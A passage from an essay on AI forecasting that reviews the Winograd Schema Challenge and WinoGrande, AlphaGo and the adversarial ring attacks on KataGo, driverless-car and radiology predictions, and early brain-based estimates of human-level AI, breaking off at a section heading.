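Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed in 2010 using such pronouns to test machine intelligence. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) sets out the proposal in full. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 used a similar pair in which town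 councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence.

A contestant sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, will be right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average, the same as guessing. To do better, a program has to use the word that differs between the two sentences.

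The designers also tried to keep this word from giving the answer away by itself. They ruled out a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out a pair about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The remaining questions were supposed to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably find the answer. In the councillors example, Levesque and his co-authors thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could switch the answer from one group to the other.

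They therefore believed that a successful system would need common-sense knowledge of space, time, emotions, social life and much else, and that its makers would most likely have to write this knowledge in a formal language. They held this prerequisite assumption less firmly than Bar-Hillel did. If statistical methods over large bodies of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it". They gave no date, and said only that the challenge was far beyond the state of the art at the time.

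The only contest took place in 2016. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that good schemas were slow to write (Davis managed about three an hour), so the first round used 60 ambiguous pronouns taken from existing texts. Six systems entered. Most relied on hand-supplied knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The best entry, which used a neural network, scored 58%. According to the organisers' web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and the second round, for which Davis had written new schemas, did not go ahead.

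Three years later, a system came close to human performance on the test. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result on the original schemas was 57.1%, in 2018. A system by Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people. Both 2019 systems started from a language model already trained on a very large amount of text, which their developers then trained further on pronoun problems. Such a model can compare how probable the sentence is when "the trophy" replaces "it" and when "the suitcase" does.

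Some people had predicted this. The computer scientist Ed Hovy told Leora Morgenstern in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system. Hofstadter, who had been badly wrong about chess, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without understanding language.

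Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, accept that verdict. They say it was a mistake to assume that working out what a pronoun refers to requires common sense. In their view, the challenge was easy for people and easy to score but did not adequately test common sense. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

### How WinoGrande removed statistical clues

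Some of the original schemas were easier than intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs, not trees, so the association between two words is enough to resolve the pronoun. Other researchers found this flaw in 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set, or 13.6%.

WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released in 2019, was an attempt to remove such clues automatically. An earlier survey by Kocijan, Davis and others, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), describes how they made it. Paid workers on the internet wrote the problems, each starting from a randomly chosen topic so that they would not repeat themselves, and other workers checked that people could answer them. The researchers then ran a filter:

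1. A language model turned each problem into a list of numbers.
2. The filter trained many simple classifiers, each on a random part of the data, to guess the answers from those numbers. These classifiers could do little more than add up weighted numbers.
3. If more than 75% of the classifiers solved a problem, its wording probably gave the answer away, and the filter discarded the worst cases.
4. It repeated this on what was left.

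The filter kept 12,282 problems. People got 94% of them right, and the best model of the time got 79.1%. A model of the same generation, which Sakaguchi's group had trained on WinoGrande, had reached 90.1% on the original schemas. Hidden clues had probably inflated the older scores, but the new problems may also have been harder, and Kocijan and colleagues say that many of them were flawed. A filter like this can also remove only the clues that its own language model picks up.

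The gap on WinoGrande has since narrowed. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, a model from 2023. GPT-4 is too old to show whether the best models of 2026 still score below people. A high score would also prove less now, because the problems have been public for seven years.

### Did the tasks need world knowledge?

These results may mean that the tasks never needed world knowledge and that shortcuts are enough, in which case Bar-Hillel was wrong about what translation requires. Or perhaps the tasks did need world knowledge and the models acquired some of it from text. He may then have been right about what translation requires but wrong about what a machine could come to know.

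Kocijan and colleagues favour the view that models solve these problems with shortcuts, and the models of 2019 offer good reasons to agree. Those models often chose the right noun but could not choose the right explanation for it. Yanai Elazar and others attribute the high scores to lax scoring, leftover clues, and knowledge and reasoning that leaked in from the training text. When they corrected for these, the scores dropped significantly. A model trained on pronoun problems might also use the fact that small things fit into large ones only to resolve pronouns.

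But simple word association can't account for most of the success. A score of 90.1% on 273 sentences means 246 right answers. Even if the model got all 37 of the flawed sentences right, it must also have solved 209 of the other 236, or 89%. The complaint about leaked knowledge doesn't support Bar-Hillel's view either. It matters when testing reasoning separately from memory, but he thought the machine could not get the knowledge at all.

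The answer probably differs between systems. IBM's statistical program fits the shortcut explanation, since it could choose *parc* without any representation of size. Recent language models seem more likely to have learned something about the world. GPT-4 got its WinoGrande score after seeing only a few examples, while the model that scored 79.1% had trained on thousands. GPT-4 can also translate and answer questions. It is hard to see how a separate trick for each task would produce these results, although some of the test sentences may have been in GPT-4's training text.

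Such models don't reliably use the knowledge they have. Zouhar and colleagues gave several language models the checking rule for each difficult item before they translated it, and the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. They conclude that the models can deal with these difficulties but fail to recognise them. In many cases that is too generous, because the rule often contains the answer. The rule for the nurses, for example, states that they are men and that *sestra* is the wrong word. A more telling result is that the models passed only 13% when they had to write their own rules first. To write a useful rule, a model has to notice that the nurses' sex matters and infer it from the record the nurses hold, which the kind of human reader Bar-Hillel had in mind does without trying.

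## Go: learned judgement and a hidden weakness

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's win, the New York Times published an article by George Johnson about Go, a board game that computers still played badly. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton who enjoyed the game, told Johnson that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, and maybe longer. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn in a few months to beat every existing program. Johnson added that if a computer beat a Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence.

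AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, so a forecast of 2097 was 81 years too late. Hut had judged Go programs by how little a person needed to learn to beat them. Johnson had made much the same assumption about prerequisites for Go that Hofstadter had made for chess.

Go programmers gave dates that were closer but still late. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the best programs of the time, did not like making predictions but told Wired in 2014 that it might take ten years, which was eight years too long. Big Think reported that experts expected to wait at least ten years, mainly because the moves of top professionals become much less predictable as a game goes on.

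Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, made an earlier and more accurate forecast. Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go* quotes his complaint, from a 2007 article for IEEE Spectrum, that the best programs still could not beat good human players. In that IEEE Spectrum article, Hsu also predicted a machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He was right about the timing, but he expected the machine to win by fast search, as Deep Blue had, and AlphaGo worked differently.

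Forecasters could also have extended the trend in handicap games. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones, so the number a program needs measures how far behind it is. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a 1998 game in which a leading program, The Many Faces of Go, started with 29 extra stones and still lost to a strong amateur. In 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional with nine extra stones, and in 2013 Crazy Stone beat another with four. A straight line through the two wins reaches an even game in about 2017. But neither professional was among the best in the world at the time, so the line overstates how close the programs were to the top players. According to *Computer Go*, Crazy Stone then lost an even match to the German amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut, which makes Coulom's caution look reasonable.

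### Why the chess method did not carry over

Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A typical Go position offers about 250 moves, compared with 35 in chess. Even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, searching six plies takes about 16 million positions in Go and fewer than 50,000 in chess. That is a serious handicap, but a machine as fast as Deep Blue could still examine 16 million positions in a tenth of a second.

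The harder problem was scoring the positions at the end of the search. A chess program can get a useful estimate by counting pieces. In Go all stones are worth the same, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight dozens of moves later. Nobody found a short formula that captured this.

Strong players could often judge such positions at a glance, and *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes Go as a game people play mainly by intuition and feel. Many programmers concluded that a machine would need something similar. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, said in the New York Times article *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) that a strong Go program would teach researchers more about "making computers think like people" than a strong chess program would.

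### From random games to trained networks

In 2006 Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which does without a scoring formula by playing the game to its end. To judge a position, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game is over, when it is easy to count who has won. One random game is nearly worthless as evidence, but if White wins 600 out of 1,000, White is probably ahead. The program concentrates these games on promising moves by repeating four steps:

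1. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves it has already examined, and at each turn prefers moves that have won often or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to its tree.
3. It plays a random game from there.
4. It records the result for every move on the path it took.

A decade after Deep Blue, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new Go algorithm could take on strong human players. The algorithm simulates thousands of random games, then plays the move it has tried most often. Random games are a poor guide when a group of stones can survive only if the player finds one exact reply. On the full board, programs stayed at amateur level until AlphaGo.

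AlphaGo kept the tree and added two neural networks. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players until it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make the moves from games it won more likely. This self-play also produced millions of positions with known winners, which DeepMind used to train the value network. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, something nobody could write a formula to do.

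To choose where to search next, AlphaGo adds a bonus to each move's average result so far. The bonus is proportional to

P × √N ÷ (1 + n),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried that move, and N is the number of tries for all moves together. Suppose AlphaGo has made 100 tries among three moves. The numbers below are made up.

| Move | P | Tries (n) | Average result | Bonus | Total |
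| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The policy network gave A the highest probability, so A got most of the early tries. B now has the highest total, so the search tries it next. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played from there, and uses that number to update the averages along the path. If B keeps doing well, it will get more tries than A, and AlphaGo will play it.

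This is close to Shannon's selective "type B" design, except that AlphaGo learned which lines are promising, while Shannon expected a programmer to write rules for choosing them.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee 4–1 the following March. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game against Lee, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as defying "centuries of conventional wisdom". The search chose this move even though the network trained on human games had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play it, according to David Silver, who led the project.

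DeepMind then stopped training on human games. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, was given only the rules and started from random play. Its tree search usually found better moves than its network would have picked alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero, announced that December, applied the same procedure to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

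### Was intuition needed after all?

Chess was an easier case than Go for critics of human-anchored forecasts, because Deep Blue had little that resembled a grandmaster's judgement, whereas AlphaGo had something that did. DeepMind reported in Nature that AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, and suggested that this was perhaps closer to how people play.

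The networks can also play well without search. David Wu built KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, on AlphaZero's method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that KataGo's network, choosing moves without looking ahead, was about as strong as a top-100 European player. If "intuition" means judging a position quickly from experience, without working through the consequences, it is hard to deny that KataGo has some.

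The people who said Go needed intuition were partly right. Like Bar-Hillel on translation, they identified something the task needs but misjudged how a machine could get it. Nobody had to work out how a professional recognises a good shape, and the machine did not have to think like a person about anything else. AlphaGo Zero developed its judgement by playing nearly five million games against itself in three days, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

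The forecasts are hard to grade because the believers in intuition described the winning program better than Hsu did, yet Hsu's date was right and Hut's was 81 years off. The believers were roughly right that a program would need intuition, but treating it as a human faculty that machines were nowhere near having led to a bad date. Hsu may have been lucky, since nobody built his fast-search machine and it might well not have succeeded by 2017.

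### The rings that KataGo misjudged

If KataGo judged positions as a strong human player does, it should fail in roughly the same places. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a second program only to beat KataGo. This attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

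The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early under a scoring rule made for computer play. Those wins could be dismissed as a technicality, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The researchers trained a new attacker against the corrected version, and it exploited a weakness in KataGo's play itself.

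The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures the whole group. An ordinary player would see the danger and make the ring safe in time. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker won all 1,048 games against the corrected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo made 4,096 passes down its search tree per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million passes, which take over an hour a move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

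Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's co-authors, learned the trick from the game records and repeated it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the same trick to beat several more leading programs.

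The experiment was unequal because no human champion has to face an opponent who has practised against a frozen copy of them for millions of moves. People might also show strange weaknesses under that treatment. But this explains only how the researchers found the flaw. KataGo can fail to recognise that a ring of stones is about to die, which a person strong enough to beat Lee would know. Expecting KataGo to know it too is the transfer assumption, which fails here within Go itself, whereas the abilities Deep Blue lacked lie outside chess.

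### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play training games (0.08% at first) started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated KataGo, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule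 for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups.

| Repair | Type of attack | Search passes per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
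| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 passes, but only 4% when it used 4,096. No repair stopped every new attack, though, and most of the successful attacks were further variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to counter, which suggests that KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

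The vision transformer's failure also makes it unlikely that the convolutional network causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play does. If both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither has a reason to attack one, so the games rarely expose the mistake. So although self-play removed the need for human games, it may have left out something that human opponents would have taught.

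KataGo remains extremely strong against ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but he had two extra stones in each game, according to a Chinese match report, 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. Most observers still expected him to lose the match. He won the deciding game by protecting his lead and avoiding fights. Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat it.

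A month later Ke said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be idiots, even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) also reports his view that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 had he known the trick. His claim about AlphaGo is untested, and outsiders can't test it because DeepMind never released the program. It isn't far-fetched, though, since Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero using a moderate amount of search. Even if Ke is right, the hundred-year forecast was still wrong, because Hut doubted that machines would soon match people at ordinary good play, and by 2017 machines had surpassed people at it.

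## Driving and radiology: forecasts that came too early

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. Four years later, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Hut had expected machines to need another century for Go, whereas Brin and Hinton expected too much too soon. An old explanation for this kind of mistake applies to Brin's forecast.

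### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is Hans Moravec's observation that computers can play checkers more easily than they can match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while people have played chess for less than two thousand, so the brain is probably very efficient at seeing and moving but clumsy at recent skills like chess.

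The old skills are also hard to program by hand because, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky put it, "we're least aware of what our minds do best". A driver who slows down because a child on the pavement looks about to run usually can't list the cues behind that judgment.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses the paradox to predict that AI should reach human level first on tasks where it has a large advantage in training data and evolution has given people no especially good algorithm. He concluded that scientific reasoning was more exposed to automation than many people thought, because the brain lacks the highly efficient methods for it that it has for sight and movement. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis 20 months later is consistent with that conclusion.

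The rule predicts only the order in which AI will acquire skills, not the dates. It is also unreliable for some old skills, such as recognising faces, which neural networks now do very well. For driving, it suggests that a forecast based on how easy the task feels will probably be too early, but it gives no estimate of how early.

### Five promises about driving

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
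| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Public driverless rides began near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A commercial ride service using its own driverless cars | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Still a small minority in 2026 |
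| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at large scale in big cities | 2019 | Its company Cruise ran a small paid service from 2022, and GM gave up on robotaxis in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Still far short in 2026 |

Brin was about three years early, if a service in a few suburbs counts. The other four forecasts have not come true at all.

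The forecasts were too early, as the difficulty assumption predicts. Most adults learn to drive in a few months, and few think of it as intellectually demanding. Ng's 2016 rule of thumb, that AI could soon automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, seems to cover most of what a driver does. But executives seldom explained how they chose their dates, and they had reason to impress investors and rivals. Some of them probably thought driving was easier than it is, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

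Demonstrations may also have misled forecasters. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles will complete about 99% of 100-mile test drives without one, and will look finished. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At the hypothetical car's rate, Waymo's cars would have made more than 3,300 dangerous mistakes in those three months. People rarely need to test whether a human driver can handle unusual situations, because someone who drives well for an hour can usually cope with a fallen tree.

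### Lasers and maps, or eyes and a brain

Waymo began carrying paying passengers with several aids that human drivers don't have. Its cars use lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, so they don't have to estimate it from a picture. They also carry a detailed map that Waymo made beforehand, and they take passengers only within areas that Waymo has prepared. When a car gets stuck, a person in a remote office can help. Hubbard reports 161,824 such stops in California in that quarter, or about one for every 25 rides.

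Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. In 2021 he argued that because people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution to self-driving.

The first half of that argument is sound, because human drivers show that vision plus a good enough brain is sufficient for driving. But they don't show how long it will take to build a network as good as the part of the brain that handles vision, which evolution has worked on longest. A 17-year-old learner has also had 17 years of practice at seeing, and already knows what a ball rolling into the road may mean. Human drivers also don't show that cameras are the only way to do it. Musk thought a machine driver could do without anything people drive without, which is as much an inference from the human case as Bar-Hillel's view that a machine translator would need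 what people need.

One argument for cameras is commercial and doesn't depend on a comparison with human eyes. 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务*, cites an investment bank's view that Tesla's cameras and light use of maps make each car cheaper. Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, describes Tesla as betting on end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to go from camera images to steering and braking. If it works, Tesla should be able to enter new cities faster than Waymo. Paxton sees some evidence for this in Wayve, a company with a similar strategy that once drove through 90 cities in 90 days.

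So far Waymo is well ahead:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First public rides with nobody in charge in the car | October 2020 | January 2026 |
| Autonomous miles, late 2026 | Over 300 million | Over 10 million, perhaps including supervised ones |
| Where it operates | 15 US cities | Mostly Texas and Florida |

The head of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, said Waymo had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026).

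Tesla's total comes from Kothari. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that the company did not say whether the total includes trips with a supervisor on board. It probably does, because 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports only about two million driverless miles at the end of September. Driverless distance would have had to grow fivefold in nine weeks to reach the total, which is possible, since it had grown about eightfold over the previous quarter. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of just over 1,300 vehicles in the fleet. The million robotaxis Musk forecast were to be largely customers' own cars, converted by a software update that has not arrived.

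Still, Tesla now carries passengers without a driver or lidar, so people who said cameras could never be enough were also wrong.

### Driving safely into roadworks

Over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than comparable human drivers would have had, according to the company's own figures, reported by Nusca.

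Yet on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 that was closed for construction. On another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides for over two months after similar incidents in May, but the corrections it made then did not prevent new ones.

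Almost any person with a crash record like Waymo's would recognise a closed road. The transfer assumption is that the car would too, and it fails here much as it did with KataGo, which could beat professionals yet fail to detect that a ring of stones was about to be captured. In the worst case of this kind, in San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver might well have hit her too, but would have been very unlikely to drive on with her under the car.

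Neither example invalidates the crash statistics. A fleet can make mistakes no sober adult would make and still injure fewer people than human drivers do, because it avoids many common human mistakes, such as texting at the wheel.

### How fast driverless trips will spread

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel of experts and experienced forecasters what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in cars that don't need a person ready to take over. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments), forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

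Mayland's numbers come from assuming that the share doubles every year:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% by late 2027, and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% by late 2030.

The experts' median implies that the share triples every year, since 0.27% × 3³ ≈ 7.3%. By late 2026 the share should be about 1.1% on Mayland's path and 2.4% on the experts'. Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024. Half a million a week would be roughly 0.9% of the market, if the market has stayed the same size and other companies provide few driverless trips.

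So Mayland is closer, and even he may prove too optimistic. Waymo had already passed 400,000 rides a week by February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*), so growth since then has been well short of doubling. A rapid expansion by Tesla could change this.

Mayland thinks he differs from the experts because he gave more weight to regulation and physical obstacles. The experts seem to have expected driverless cars to spread about as fast as AI improves. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, as companies expand city by city and deal with one set of rules after another.

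### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton said in 2016 that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. He added that it might take ten years, which ended in November 2026.

His forecast doesn't rest on the difficulty assumption, which would have given a much later date because radiologists train for more than a decade. Reading X-rays, unlike driving, is a visual task that evolution didn't prepare people for. Hospitals also hold millions of labelled images, so by Erdil's rule the task should be a good early candidate for AI.

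Hinton was right almost at once about one narrow task, spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford trained a network called CheXNet on about 112,000 chest X-rays and compared it with four radiologists on 420 others. On a score lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, CheXNet got 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The radiologists worked without the patient's history or earlier scans, which they would normally have.

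But in 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia often lost accuracy on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, so this information helped predict it in training but not elsewhere. A radiologist who can recognise pneumonia in New York can also recognise it in Indiana, and it's natural to assume the same of software.

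Later systems did better under realistic conditions. Kristina Lång led a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which software gave each mammogram a risk score. Radiologists still read every image, but only one, instead of the usual two, read those scored as low-risk. Two read the high-risk images, with the software's markings. In the trial's 2025 results, screening with the software found 29% more cancers than standard screening and took 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

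### The task and the job

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's website that scores public predictions, marks Hinton's forecast as missed because AI had not displaced radiologists by about 2021. The Ledger reviewed this verdict in August 2026 and kept it. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Demand was still growing in 2025, when the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. In a February 2025 projection, the national supply grows by about a quarter between 2023 and 2055, but the shortage continues.

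These figures show that Hinton's advice about training was bad, but not whether software reads scans better than people do, which is what his forecast literally said. Reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's job, which also includes tasks such as choosing which scan to do, taking biopsies and discussing results with other doctors. A 2013 study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their time reading images.

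If software cut that reading by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, it would save 0.36 × 0.44, or about 16%, of a radiologist's working time. If the hospital's total workload then grew by 19%, it would need as many radiologists as before. The trial covered only breast screening, so this is an illustration, but it shows how a very useful tool can leave employment unchanged.

Hinton's advice makes sense only with the transfer assumption. A person who read scans better than radiologists would almost certainly be a radiologist and could do the rest of the work, but software that reads scans can't take a biopsy. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

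A taxi driver's job is much closer to a single task, so automating the task should affect the job sooner. There are signs of this in Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) includes data showing that ride-hailing drivers there have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived, though other things may have contributed to the fall.

### Ability, rules and money

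The best explanation for nearly all the failed driving forecasts due by 2021 is that the cars couldn't yet drive well enough. If regulation had been the main reason, the forecasts should have come true in places with few rules, but they failed there too. Texas has long been permissive, and Tesla started its robotaxi service there. In 2025 Musk planned to have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. 刘 reports that about 20 were running without supervision in June 2026, and Musk was waiting for better software before adding more.

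Since then, money has mattered more. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that loss came from the division's other businesses. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles that quarter had no rider on board. The cars make just under five stops for remote help per thousand miles, whether or not anyone is inside, so that expense grows with the distance driven.

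Regulation has slowed Waymo too, but its clearest recent effect, the freeway ban, responds to something the cars can't yet do reliably, so counting it as a regulatory delay would be misleading. The effect of liability is harder to separate from the cars' technical limits. A driverless taxi company can't blame a driver for a crash, so it has reason to expand cautiously even where the law would let it go faster.

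In radiology, much of the delay up to about 2021 came from software that wasn't good enough, because systems that did well on one hospital's images could fail on another's. After that, testing and liability probably account for more of it. The Swedish trial enrolled its first patients in 2021, the year Hinton's five-year forecast ran out, and took several years to show that the software was safe to use. In the United States a doctor still normally signs the report and can be sued over a missed tumour, so a hospital that removed the doctor would have to find someone else to take that risk. Even without those obstacles, image-reading software wouldn't do the work that took up most of the hours in the Vancouver study.

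## Brain-based estimates of when human-level AI will arrive

Forecasts about driving or radiology each concern one kind of work. To predict when AI will reach human level in general, several forecasters have started from the amount of computation a brain does. Their predictions have ranged from 2010 to the 2050s.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec made an early brain-based forecast of human-level AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. As Yudkowsky (2021) explains in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec started with the retina, because scientists understand its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. From it he estimated that the whole brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ (ten trillion) operations a second. He then extrapolated from past computer speeds that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers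 reached that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not arrive when he expected.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a figure 2,000 times higher, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. In 2001 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach it in 2023.

Even a disagreement that large has a limited effect on the forecast date. If computers double in speed every year, a thousandfold error about the brain's computing power moves the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue with partly imaginary opponents, and his imaginary Moravec makes this point, saying that such an error would only delay human-level AI until 2020, which was also too early.

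So Moravec's count of the brain's operations can't have been the main problem. He also assumed that engineers with a fast enough computer would soon work out how to make it intelligent. The method that later made the most progress was training large neural networks, which takes vastly more computation than running them. Yudkowsky points out that Moravec could hardly have accounted for this, since most AI programs in 1988 had no long training phase.

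### Cotra's six anchors

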